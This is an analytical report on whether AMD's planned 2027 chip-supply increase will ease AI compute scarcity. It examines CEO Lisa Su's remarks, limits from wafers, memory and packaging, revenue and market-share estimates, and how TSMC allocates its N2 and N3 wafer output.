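# Whether AMD's 2027 capacity ramp will ease AI compute scarcity

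## What AMD promised for 2027 and how an AI chip reaches a customer

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors and AI chips. It competes with Intel in server CPUs (general-purpose processors) and is Nvidia's closest rival in accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI (often called AI GPUs). In October 2026 its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that AMD would substantially increase its chip supply in 2027. AI compute, the processing capacity available to train and run AI models, was scarce at the time. Buyers wanted more of it than sellers could deliver at current prices.

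AMD's planned increase will probably get more AI compute to some buyers in 2027, but compute looks likely to stay scarce through much of the year. AMD can ship only as many chips as its suppliers' wafers, packaging and memory allow, and demand keeps growing while those suppliers expand.

### What Su said in Taipei

Su spoke to reporters on October 6, during a trip to see suppliers. The fullest English version of her remarks is the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026). She said AMD had managed to raise its supply during 2026 and "we're going to substantially increase our supply in 2027". She expected very high demand for several years, "and so we need more advanced wafer capacity". AMD was now planning three to five years ahead. The trip was partly to make sure suppliers could raise production of both CPUs and accelerators.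 She had already met Foxconn, which assembles servers, and was about to meet TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes AMD's advanced chips. Later that day she flew to South Korea, home of the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

She made the remark about wafers in reply to a different question, whether TSMC had talked to AMD about a possible investment in Texas. She did not answer that question directly.

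Other accounts have her going a little further. *AMD's chief says demand is outrunning supply* (Stan, 2026) paraphrases her as saying that AMD could use more supply than the 2027 increase will bring. *苏姿丰：AI芯片需求非常旺盛，AMD将持续大幅扩产* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社), reports that AMD added capacity in 2026 but demand was higher still, that supply would rise a great deal in 2027, and that the company needed more capacity. She did not say outright that the 2027 increase would fall short, but she probably would not have asked for more wafers immediately after mentioning it if she expected it to close the gap.

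She gave no number of chips, no percentage, no split between CPUs and accelerators and no timetable within the year, so it is hard to test whether AMD delivers on "substantially." The growth in supply during 2026 makes this harder, because a company whose output rises through one year will produce more the next year even if output stays at its final quarterly level. As an invented example, suppose AMD produced 100, 115, 130 and 145 units in the four quarters of 2026, or 490 in all. If it then produced 145 a quarter throughout 2027, the total would be 580, about 18% more, without any new capacity after December 2026.

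Su had already made a similar promise in Taipei in May. The Manila Times' *AMD ramping up Taiwan capacity as global CPU market tightens* (2026) reported that she called the CPU market "tight" and said demand was significantly higher than anyone at AMD had predicted a year earlier. She expected supply to rise every quarter of 2026, with significantly more planned for 2027 and beyond. Her May remarks were mainly about CPUs. The October promise also covered accelerators but gave no new information about quantities.

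Su has an interest in describing demand as strong, since she sells the chips and runs a company whose market value had just passed $1 trillion. 财联社 also reported in October that some investors were increasingly worried about overcapacity. AMD's investment plans are better evidence than her words, because companies do not usually commit such large sums to meet demand they doubt. AMD said in May that it would invest more than $10 billion in Taiwan's chip industry, and according to Stan, Su repeated the pledge in October. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that she told a May briefing AMD was investing alongside its partners so that capacity would exist later in 2026 and in each year through 2029.

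But the $10 billion does little to provide the wafers Su was asking for in October. She said the money would go mainly to advanced packaging, substrates (the boards on which finished chips sit) and the manufacturing of complete server racks. She also said these investments take a long time to produce results because the partners must first secure land, buildings and equipment.

### From wafer to data center

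AMD has owned no chip factories since 2009, when it spun them off as GlobalFoundries. An advanced factory costs many billions of dollars and has to run close to full to earn that back, which is hard for a single designer whose sales vary from year to year. A foundry, which makes chips designed by other companies, can fill its factories with orders from many customers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with AMD CEO Lisa Su About Solving Hard Problems*, Su described AMD as "a fabless company or a design company", where "fabless" means without factories. In May 2026 she called AMD's reliance on the foundry TSMC a bet that had turned out very well.

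In a shortage, AMD cannot decide on its own to make more chips. It has to win a larger allocation, the share of a supplier's limited output promised to one customer, from several suppliers at once.

Production starts with a wafer, a silicon disc on which a foundry makes many chips at once. TSMC builds AMD's circuits on it layer by layer over months. Each new generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, fits more circuitry into the same area than the last. AMD's newest server CPU, Venice, uses TSMC's 2-nanometer node, N2, and had begun its production ramp by May 2026.

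The finished wafer is cut into dies, the small rectangles that hold the circuits. Some dies have flaws, and the share that works is called the yield. Yield matters as much as the number of wafers. A foundry that raises it from 60% to 72% gets 20% more good dies from the same wafers. AMD also divides its large chips into several smaller dies, so that a single flaw spoils less of the wafer. Su called this AMD's second big bet.

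The dies then go through advanced packaging, which Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site, describes as the last step of chipmaking, when chips are assembled and sealed. For an accelerator, this means placing several dies next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and wiring them together so densely that they work as one part. TSMC's main method is called CoWoS. Other companies supply the memory, and AMD's newest accelerators use the latest generation, HBM4.

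Customers can't use a packaged accelerator on its own. AMD now sells complete racks called Helios, each with 72 MI455X accelerators, 18 Venice CPUs and the networking that lets them share work. AMD lists Sanmina, Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec among the manufacturers helping to build them. The rack then goes to a data center, where the buyer must have floor space, cooling and electricity ready. At AMD's July event, Su told reporters that the company and its customers had to plan years ahead for chips, power, data centers and the whole supply chain, according to *苏姿丰坚定“看多”AI算力* by Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技.

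Each of these stages takes time. A wafer that TSMC starts in the last weeks of 2027 won't add to that year's AI compute, and a rack delivered to an unfinished building can't be used until the power is on. When Su talks about supply, she means chips that AMD can sell, which customers can't use until later.

### Why AI agents need CPUs as well

For some years the shortage of AI compute was mostly a shortage of accelerators. Newswav's *AMD CEO says rapid AI growth brings CPUs back into focus* reported that Su said in May that CPU demand had been fairly flat while attention was on GPUs. She said this had changed because of inference, which is running a trained model, and AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

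When a user types a request to a simple chatbot, the request goes to the model and accelerators produce an answer, whereas an agent puts the request into a loop. Slides that AMD (2026) showed in July divide this loop into sub-agents, reasoning and tool use, with an orchestration layer that keeps the steps in order. For example, when an agent fixes a bug in a program, the model runs on accelerators to read the code and propose a change. Ordinary software running on CPUs then opens the files, applies the change and runs the tests. The results go back to the model, and the loop may repeat dozens of times. Su said in July that agents need large numbers of GPUs for inference and large numbers of CPUs to orchestrate each step.

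AMD's forecasts for the CPU market have risen quickly. In May, Su projected growth of more than 35% a year for five years. The July slides put the market for data-center CPUs at about $26 billion in 2025 and about $220 billion in 2030, which is growth of more than 50% a year. At 35% a year, it would reach only about $117 billion by 2030. The two forecasts may not cover the same products, and AMD hopes to sell into this market, so the dollar amounts deserve some suspicion. It is easier to believe that the market will grow, because that follows from how agents work.

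The "supply" for 2027 includes both server CPUs and accelerators. Both start as advanced wafers, but server CPUs don't need HBM beside their dies. AMD could therefore deliver many more CPUs in 2027 while a memory shortage held back its accelerators. Su's statement would still be true, but customers waiting for accelerators would see little improvement.

### The scarcest input sets the output

An accelerator needs all of its parts. Ten thousand sets of dies with memory for six thousand make six thousand accelerators and a pile of dies. In general:

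shipments = min(accelerators the wafers allow, accelerators the packaging allows, accelerators the memory allows)

Here "min" means the smallest of the numbers in the brackets, each of which is the number of accelerators that the supply of one input allows. For wafers, it is the number of wafers times the good dies per wafer, divided by the dies per accelerator. For memory, it is the number of usable HBM stacks divided by the stacks per accelerator.

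Suppose AMD has enough wafers in a given period for 1.2 million accelerators, enough packaging for 1.0 million and enough memory for 0.8 million. It ships 0.8 million, because each accelerator needs all three. The table shows shipments, in millions of accelerators, when AMD raises one input at a time.

| Case | Wafers allow | Packaging allows | Memory allows | AMD ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
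| 20% more wafers | 1.44 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% more memory | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 50% more memory | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Adding 20% more wafers does not increase shipments, while adding 20% more memory increases them by 20%. Adding 50% more memory increases shipments by only 25%, because packaging becomes the limit. News of a new factory or a larger wafer order is therefore weak evidence of how many accelerators AMD will ship, unless wafers are the scarcest input at the time.

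In *AMD to ramp up CPU, GPU supply in 2027*, an article in the trade publication Network World (Singal, 2026), Danish Faruqui of the consultancy Fab Economics warns that if Samsung and SK Hynix get poor yields on early HBM4 memory, this will immediately limit AMD's shipments, however much silicon it has. Pareekh Jain, another consultant, says that delays in new wafer, packaging or memory capacity could each hold AMD back. Singal concludes that capacity will probably stay tight and prices high through much of 2027.

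The same arithmetic applies at the next stage. The 0.8 million accelerators in the example would fill about 11,100 Helios racks, which would need 200,000 Venice CPUs. If AMD had only 150,000 CPUs, it could complete about 8,300 racks, and some 200,000 accelerators would have to wait or go into other systems. Su describes the CPU market as tight, so a shortage like this is a real possibility, and it is worth keeping in mind when AMD reports only one of the two numbers.

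The formula is a simplification. Companies hold stocks, so a memory shortage need not stop production in the same month. AMD can also shift some wafers between products, and yields tend to improve with practice. These adjustments can hide a bottleneck for a few weeks, but they matter less over a full year because stocks run out and factories are slow to build. TechSpot's *AMD vows to massively increase AI chip supply in 2027* (2026) reports that new factories take years across the industry, even when the money is there.

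### How to tell whether scarcity is easing

AI compute can become harder to get even if AMD ships more chips, because demand can grow faster than supply. If sellers deliver 10 million units to buyers who want 13 million, and a year later deliver 15 million to buyers who want 20 million, the shortfall grows from 3 million to 5 million even though shipments have risen by half. Any test of whether scarcity has eased therefore has to compare supply with demand. Lead times, prices relative to list price, and unfilled orders are reasonably good signs of the gap between them.

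Lead time, the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods, is the most direct sign of scarcity for an ordinary buyer, and it should fall when supply catches up. An average lead time can mislead, because a supplier may deliver promptly to large customers who reserved capacity years earlier while everyone else waits as long as before.

One sign of scarcity is that buyers pay more than the list price, the seller's official price, to get a product sooner. As supply catches up, that premium should shrink, and discounts may return. But the premium can also disappear because the seller raises the list price. A buyer who used to pay 20% over a list price of $100 is no better off paying a new list price of $120, so both the premium and the list price need tracking. Large buyers also negotiate in private, so outsiders often have to rely on resellers' quotes and the hourly rates for renting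 accelerators in the cloud.

Unfilled orders, or backlog, are orders that suppliers have not yet delivered. A falling backlog usually means that deliveries are outpacing new orders. But worried buyers sometimes order the same capacity from two suppliers and cancel one order later, which makes the backlog grow more than real demand during a shortage and fall more than real demand when the shortage ends. Long-term contracts also inflate the backlog, because an order for delivery in 2029 counts as unfilled in 2027 even if nobody is waiting for it yet.

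The strongest evidence that scarcity is easing would be shorter lead times for buyers without special contracts, falling prices and fewer overdue orders, all while total shipments were still rising. If shipments were falling too, weaker demand would be a more likely cause than AMD's capacity increase.

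## How much AMD's increase would add to world AI computing power

Su gave no figures in Taipei for "substantially", but AMD published a 2027 revenue forecast four weeks later that offers the closest estimate. If AMD meets that forecast, it will probably supply around a tenth of the AI compute sold worldwide in 2027, up from about a twentieth in late 2025. The increase would be large for AMD but fairly small relative to world supply, and lower supply from its rivals may offset some of it.

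### AMD's results and its outlook

On November 3, AMD reported revenue of $13.38 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from a year earlier. Data-center revenue was about $8.55 billion, up 97% from a year earlier and 27% from the previous quarter, according to Blackwood's *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (2026). AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $17 billion, plus or minus 3%.

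Su told analysts that AMD's total revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027. She expected revenue to roughly double for server CPUs and more than double for AI accelerators, according to 郑's *AMD强劲财报刺激盘后股价大涨，预计明年营收增超80%* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Data-center products would bring in over 80% of total revenue, while the PC market would shrink.

AMD's recent forecasts have been too low. In August it told investors to expect server revenue to grow more than 80% in the second half of 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). But Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled in the third quarter. AMD's 2027 outlook is therefore worth taking seriously, even though it comes from the company selling the chips.

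Part of the 80% growth will already be in place when 2027 begins. AMD's revenue was about $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If the first quarter brought in about $10 billion and the fourth matches the forecast, revenue for the year will be roughly $52 billion. If sales then stayed at the fourth-quarter level throughout 2027, revenue would be $68 billion, or 31% growth. To reach 80% growth, or about $93 billion, AMD's average quarter in 2027 would have to be about 37% higher than the last quarter of 2026. That would require more supply, but the increase would be much smaller than 80% suggests.

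Reports of the call differ on whether AMD can meet demand. In *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, Wheatley (2026) reports that investors worried about Intel's ability to supply, but that Su said AMD had no such problem. 郑 reports that she acknowledged demand was still higher than supply. Both can be true, since AMD may have secured enough parts to meet its own forecast while its customers want more than that.

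### Why revenue is a poor count of chips

AMD doesn't publish how its data-center revenue divides between CPUs and accelerators, or how many accelerators it sells. The research group Epoch AI estimates both. To compare chips of different strengths, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

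Two quarters in Epoch's data show how much the measures can diverge. The chip and computing power totals are sums across AMD's accelerator models.

| AMD accelerators | Q4 2024 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $1.8 billion | $1.7–2.4 billion |
| Chips sold | about 171,000 | about 114,000 |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | about 205,000 | about 203,000 |

AMD sold a third fewer chips, probably for somewhat more money, and delivered almost exactly the same computing power because its sales shifted from the MI300X to the newer MI355X. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the MI300X at $10,000 to $15,000 and about 1.3 H100-equivalents, and the MI355X at $25,000 to $30,000 and about 2.5. Price and computing power per chip both roughly doubled, so each dollar bought about as much computing as before.

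These estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI calculates the number of chips by dividing its estimate of revenue by its estimate of price. Most of the ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, but the direction of the effect isn't in doubt.

The same thing will happen in 2027, probably on a larger scale, because AMD is moving from selling chips to selling Helios racks. The other parts in each rack raise revenue per accelerator, as they did for Nvidia. Epoch cites estimates of $44,000 to $49,000 per accelerator for Nvidia's GB200 racks, against $30,000 to $40,000 for the bare chip. AMD's share of the extra money will depend on how many racks it sells through partners such as Dell and HPE, which keep part of the price.

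Rising costs also make the figures harder to interpret. Su said prices were going up for memory and other components, according to 郑. If AMD passes those costs on, its revenue will rise without it selling more chips.

Revenue is also an imprecise guide to how many server CPUs AMD sells. In the first quarter of 2026, AMD had 46.2% of server CPU revenue but only 33.2% of the units, according to Wccftech's *AMD’s EPYC Steamrolls the Server Market With Record 46.2% Revenue Share*. Its average price was therefore about 73% above that of the rest of the market. If AMD's CPU revenue doubled, it could be selling many more processors, or a smaller number of larger, more expensive ones. Epoch's H100-equivalents exclude CPUs, so the comparisons that follow don't include AMD's CPU growth.

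### How many accelerators AMD might deliver in 2027

Estimates from before the MI455X are of little use for 2027, because the new chip is so much more powerful than the old ones. Slides that AMD showed in July give a Helios rack 1.4 exaFLOPS of 8-bit computing, or 1.4 billion billion operations per second. Divided among 72 accelerators, this is about 19 petaFLOPS each. An H100 manages about 2, so one MI455X counts as roughly 10 H100-equivalents and does the paper work of nearly four MI355Xs. (AMD also advertises "up to" 34 times the MI355X's output in running models. That is a best case chosen by the manufacturer, and the plain ratio is safer for counting supply.)

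Dolphin Research's *AMD* estimates that AMD's accelerator revenue was about $2.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from the MI355 family. At Epoch's price for the MI355X, that is around 100,000 chips, or 250,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is already out of date because volume shipments of the MI455X began in the third quarter.

The best clue to AMD's 2027 volume is the roughly 3 gigawatts of deployments expected that year, which an analyst asked Su about on the November call. According to Kovar, Su didn't dispute the number and said AMD knew which data centers the accelerators were going to. By Epoch's rule of thumb, a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips because of cooling, networking and other equipment. The MI355X is rated at 1,400 watts, so each one needs about 2.8 kilowatts of total power, and 3 gigawatts would run a little over a million of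 them. The MI455X probably needs more. At 3 to 4 kilowatts each, 3 gigawatts would support 750,000 to 1 million accelerators, or about 7 to 10 million H100-equivalents.

The bank UBS estimates a much higher number, about 1.9 million AMD accelerators in 2027. This is hard to reconcile with either 3 gigawatts or the revenue outlook. Three gigawatts would leave less than 1.6 kilowatts for each accelerator, barely more than the older MI355X uses by itself. And if data-center products bring in 80% of $93 billion, and accelerators account for half of that, 1.9 million of them would sell for an average of about $20,000. During a shortage, AMD would be charging less for its best chip than for the previous one. UBS may be counting chips that AMD's suppliers produce rather than chips that customers install, or the 3 gigawatts may leave out some buyers. But a million accelerators looks like a much more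 realistic estimate of the AI compute people can use in 2027.

### AMD's share of a fast-growing total

In the fourth quarter of 2025, AMD sold about 226,000 of the roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, or 5%. Nvidia's share was 65.5%. These figures are from Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which covers the five largest chip designers.

AMD's share had been higher in the fourth quarter of 2024, when it had nearly 11% of about 1.9 million, based on adding up Epoch's table. Over the next year, world sales more than doubled while AMD's rose by about a tenth. Epoch points to American export controls, which blocked a chip AMD had designed for China, and to weak demand for the MI325X as reasons for AMD's slower growth, so a lack of supply doesn't seem to have been the main cause, at least in the first half of 2025. More supply would have done little for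 AMD then, and it will help in 2027 only if buyers want the MI455X as much as Su believes they do.

Epoch AI estimated on October 29, 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year, which is still cited, is too high for today because it covers the period since 2022 and includes the surge of 2023. Google's chips have kept close to the newer rate, going from 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 to about 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, based on the Broadcom shipments in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

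To keep a constant share, AMD has to multiply its computing power by 2.5 each year. Suppose sellers worldwide deliver 100 units of computing power in 2026, 5 of them from AMD, and 250 in 2027. If AMD triples its output to 15, it supplies 10 of the 150 units added, or about 7%. The table gives other cases.

| AMD's output multiplies by | AMD's units in 2027 | Share of the 250 sold | Share of the 150 added |
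|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 15 | 6% | 7% |
| 4.5 | 22.5 | 9% | 12% |
| 6 | 30 | 12% | 17% |

In the first row AMD doubles its output, which anyone would call a substantial increase, and still loses ground.

The 3-gigawatt figure suggests that the bottom two rows apply. If Epoch's trend continues from 4.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, world sales will be about 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. AMD's 7 to 10 million would be 9% to 12% of the 2027 total, and several times the computing power it is likely to have sold in 2026. That increase is much steeper than the rise in AMD's revenue, and most of it comes from the new chip's better performance.

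This is an extrapolation and could be wrong in either direction. Epoch sees some signs that growth is slowing further, though they are too weak to rule out chance. If world sales only double in 2027, AMD's share would be 11% to 15%. But the trend didn't include sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, and a fast start for Rubin would raise the total and lower AMD's share. Epoch also counts chips when sellers deliver them, so some of the 2027 total won't be running until 2028.

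Even in the most favorable of these cases, other companies would supply more than four-fifths of the world's new AI compute. Epoch's trend covers the whole industry, including AMD, so adding AMD's growth on top of it would be a mistake. Demand has outrun supply even while sales were growing 2.5-fold a year, so AMD's chips would provide extra relief only if they raised the industry total above that trend.

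### Added supply and diverted supply

How much AMD's increase would add to world AI computing power depends on its supplies, which come from the same few companies that supply its rivals. Nearly all advanced AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google and Amazon, pass through TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated in November 2026). Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory.

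Suppose those suppliers make enough memory for 100 accelerators a year, and AMD gets enough for 10. The next year AMD gets enough for 20, but the suppliers haven't expanded. AMD could accurately announce that it had doubled its output, but its rivals would make 80 accelerators instead of 90, and total production would still be 100.

If memory suppliers expand production enough for 130 accelerators, AMD could again go from 10 to 20 while its rivals go from 90 to 110, a world gain of 30. AMD adds to the world total only if its rivals would have left some of the new memory unused, perhaps because they lacked the wafers to go with it, or if AMD's own orders or money led to the memory factory being built. Otherwise, the rivals would have bought that memory and made the 10 extra accelerators themselves, and the credit for the gain belongs to whoever built the factory.

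The general rule is:

net addition = computing power of AMD's extra chips − computing power that rivals would have made from the same inputs

The second term can even be larger than the first. According to AMD's slides, a Helios rack has 50% more high-bandwidth memory than Nvidia's competing Vera Rubin rack, but only 15% more 8-bit computing power. If memory is the scarce input, each terabyte that moves from Nvidia to AMD yields about 23% less computing power (1.15 / 1.5 ≈ 0.77), measured in H100-equivalents.

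A large memory lets an AMD rack hold bigger models and serve more users at once. Peak speed doesn't capture these benefits, so it isn't enough to show that the design is wasteful. Epoch found in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the choice of measure matters a good deal. The calculation could also favor AMD if wafers were the scarce input instead.

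Su's statements don't show whether AMD's supply comes from new capacity or is diverted from other customers. She said the company had worked to secure wafers, substrates, packaging and memory for 2027, but a company can secure parts either by paying for a new production line or by outbidding someone for an existing one. AMD's $10 billion for Taiwan is the most promising sign that some of the supply is new, because it pays for capacity that doesn't exist yet, though other customers might have financed some of the same plants if AMD hadn't. Diverting supply can also lead to new capacity after a few years, since a supplier with firm orders from two large rivals has more reason to build than a supplier with orders from one.

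The distinction may not matter to a single buyer. A company that can't get Nvidia's chips is better off getting AMD's, regardless of who would otherwise have had the memory. But across the whole market, that company's gain means another buyer waits longer.

Epoch AI's data will allow a rough check of whether AMD's increase adds to the world total. Epoch's *AI chip components documentation* describes quarterly estimates, so far through the end of 2025, of the wafers, packaging and memory that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon each use. If AMD's share rises in 2027 while world sales stay on or below the old trend, most of its increase was probably diverted from rivals. If world sales grow well over 2.5-fold, AMD is more likely to have added to the total, though Nvidia's Rubin could produce the same growth without AMD.

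## Wafers: how TSMC divides its limited output

TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers on December 4, 2026 that the company had no spare wafers. AMD's 2027 capacity increase will therefore have to come mostly from wafers that TSMC has already promised it. AMD is better placed than most designers of AI chips, because the main dies of its newest products use TSMC's N2 node while its rivals compete for N3. Using N2 helps AMD's server CPUs more than its accelerators, which need wafers from both nodes.

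### Which production lines limit AMD

TSMC can't finish an N3 wafer as an N2 wafer, and moving a chip from one node to the other requires a costly redesign. So the total number of advanced wafers matters less to AMD than the number made on the nodes its products use.

AMD's July slides list the MI455X as "2nm | 3nm" and Venice as "2nm | 6nm". *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that the MI455X uses N2 for the dies that do the arithmetic and N3 for the supporting dies. The table lists AMD's products alongside the others that compete for N2 and N3.

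| Product | N2 | N3 | Older node |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI455X | Compute dies | Supporting dies | |
| AMD Venice | Processor cores | | Supporting dies (6 nm) |
| Nvidia Rubin | | Main dies | |
| Google TPU v7 and v8 | | Main dies | |
| Amazon Trainium3 | | Main dies | |
| Phone processors | Newer models | Current models | |

Each MI455X needs dies from both nodes, so a shortage at either limits how many AMD can make. Venice is less exposed because the AI boom has probably strained 6-nanometer lines much less.

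AMD can also sell older server CPUs that need neither N2 nor N3. Su said at the December ceremony that AMD had shipped millions of EPYC processors containing dies from TSMC's first factory in Arizona, according to 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026). That factory makes 4-nanometer chips, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use the same class of process, and Nvidia is now moving to N3 with Rubin. If Blackwell orders fall in 2027, AMD may find 4-nanometer wafers easier to get. It would still need buyers for its older CPUs, and TSMC might prefer to use some of its 4-nanometer equipment to ease the N3 shortage.

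### How TSMC decides who gets wafers

Customers send a foundry forecasts, often years ahead, of how many wafers they will want on each node. The foundry uses these forecasts to decide what to build, but it can't take them at face value because, in a shortage, a customer who needs 100 wafers has a good reason to ask for 130.

A customer can strengthen its claim on wafers with a firm commitment, either by signing a long-term agreement to buy a minimum number or by paying part of the price in advance. The customer then shares the loss if demand falls short, which makes the foundry more willing to build capacity. Outsiders can see little of these commitments. Epoch AI, for instance, has to assume that chip designers' advance commitments to TSMC are included in their purchase obligations and don't appear on the balance sheet.

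TSMC then has to choose between customers who all want more. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" and find that it clearly favored AI customers over consumer electronics makers in 2026. AI chips have large dies and need complicated packaging, so TSMC earns more from each one. AI has also provided most of TSMC's growth, and the big AI laboratories have committed to buying computing power for several years. Phone makers are in a mature market and can't offer the same growth.

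AMD benefits from that preference, but so do its rivals, and Nvidia is TSMC's largest customer. AMD's main advantage is that it tends to adopt new nodes early. An early customer accepts low initial yields and gives TSMC a demanding product on which to improve the process, so it can reasonably expect some priority in wafer allocation in return. Su said in December that AMD hoped to be among the first users of A14, a node that will come after N2. TSMC also has a commercial reason to keep a strong second accelerator supplier in business, since relying on Nvidia alone would weaken TSMC's bargaining position.

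Su was planning to invest "tens of billions" during the October trip on which she sought more chip supply, according to MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026). That is much more than the $10 billion pledge for Taiwan. Such spending should also improve AMD's standing with its suppliers over several years, but it can't get AMD wafers in 2027 that TSMC lacks the machines to make.

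AMD has little chance of finding an alternative to TSMC in 2027. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, and Chiam and colleagues note that Tesla is having two of its AI chips designed for both Samsung and TSMC. But AMD would first have to redesign its dies and prove them in a new factory, so a decision made now would add almost nothing to supply in 2027.

### Why AI's share of wafers can be both 12% and 86%

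Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic output (dies that compute, as opposed to memory) in 2025. In the SemiAnalysis model, AI takes 86% of N3 output in 2027, up from just under 60% in 2026. These estimates are compatible because they cover different years and nodes.

Epoch's total of about 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers covers all production from 3 to 5 nanometers. Epoch divided TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled up for other foundries. AI's 12% is about 400,000 wafers, and most of the rest went into products such as phones and PCs. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell used 4-nanometer processes, and Google's and Amazon's main chips used 5-nanometer ones, so AI added little to demand for TSMC's 3-nanometer process, N3.

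Then all the main families of accelerators moved to N3, a much smaller pool, at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues put phone makers' use of N3 at 437,000 wafers in 2026, and phones account for only part of the roughly 40% that AI doesn't use. Total N3 output must therefore be at least about 1.1 million wafers. If AI's 400,000 wafers moved from a pool of 3.3 million to one of 1.1 million, AI's share would rise from 12% to roughly a third, even with no growth in AI demand.

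Growth in demand explains much of the remaining gap. The definitions also differ, since the SemiAnalysis figure includes networking chips and the CPUs that sit beside accelerators, while Epoch's covers only the accelerators.

Epoch's conclusion that packaging and memory were the main limits was reasonable for 2025 but is a poor guide to 2027. Foundries still make many advanced wafers for other purposes, but a company whose chip needs N3 can't use a 5-nanometer wafer.

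Phone makers use N3 wafers that could go to AI companies instead. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the phone wafers in 2026 would make about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7, if buyers could also get the memory and packaging. Much of this shift from phones to AI will already have happened by 2027. If AI's share of N3 wafers rises from 60% to 86%, AI chips get over 40% more wafers even if TSMC adds no capacity, but only 14% remains for everyone else.

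The 86% figure is SemiAnalysis's March 2026 forecast of demand. TSMC hasn't published how it will divide N3 capacity. If a memory shortage limits accelerator production, accelerator designers will need fewer wafers than SemiAnalysis assumed. Still, Wei's December remark fits the forecast well, and N3 is unlikely to be plentiful.

### Whether N2 gives AMD room to grow

AMD avoids part of this crowding by making the MI455X's compute dies on N2. Most competing accelerators in 2027 will have their main dies on N3, so Nvidia and Google usually couldn't have used AMD's N2 wafers for their current chips. If AMD had kept its compute dies on N3, it would be competing for many more of the industry's scarcest wafers.

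But AMD has to compete with phone chips for N2. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek design phone processors for TSMC's best nodes, and Chiam and colleagues expect phone makers to move to N2 partly because they can't get enough N3, which would add to that competition. The two nodes also share factory budgets and use many of the same kinds of machine, so when TSMC installs a new machine on an N2 line, it can't use that machine to expand N3.

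The MI455X still needs N3 for its supporting dies, so AMD's accelerators depend on the more crowded node. AMD's share of N2 could therefore grow quickly without increasing the number of accelerators it produces.

AMD's Venice CPUs and MI455X accelerators also compete with each other for N2 wafers, and AMD has to decide how to split them months before the products ship. Suppose AMD gets 100 N2 wafers, and each provides enough dies for either 20 accelerators or 40 CPUs. (These numbers are invented; the real ones depend on die sizes and yields.) A Helios rack needs one CPU for every four accelerators. The table shows what AMD could make if it built as many accelerators as its N3 dies allowed and used the remaining N2 wafers for CPUs.

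| N3 dies are enough for | Accelerators made | CPUs needed for racks | CPUs left to sell separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 accelerators | 1,778 | 444 | 0 |
| 1,500 accelerators | 1,500 | 375 | 625 |
| 1,000 accelerators | 1,000 | 250 | 1,750 |

In the first row, the supply of N2 wafers limits how many accelerators AMD can build, so every CPU it sells separately would leave fewer wafers for accelerators. In the other rows, N3 is the limit, and AMD can use the spare N2 wafers to make CPUs. A shortage of N3 could therefore have the same effect as a memory shortage, with plenty of CPUs for sale while customers wait for accelerators.

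Su's November outlook presumably assumes enough wafers for both. Wei's statement doesn't contradict her, because AMD's forecast relies on wafers TSMC has already allocated. But it means AMD is unlikely to exceed the forecast by much if customers want more.

### Why TSMC can't add wafers quickly

Wei made his remark at the groundbreaking for a new factory in Phoenix, with many of his largest customers present. 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026) reports that he blamed the shortage on equipment suppliers for not delivering enough machines. He pointed out executives from ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the audience, and joked that customers should remember their faces and put pressure on them instead of on TSMC. 東森美洲電視's *台積電鳳凰城P5動土！魏哲家：AI旺產能真的不夠* (2026) gives a similar account.

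Su then asked for wafers as soon as she took the stage, according to 鉅亨網's *#亞利桑那廠 新聞*, a Taiwanese financial news page that summarized CNBC's report. The exchange was good-humored, so it isn't evidence that AMD asked for a particular number of wafers and TSMC refused.

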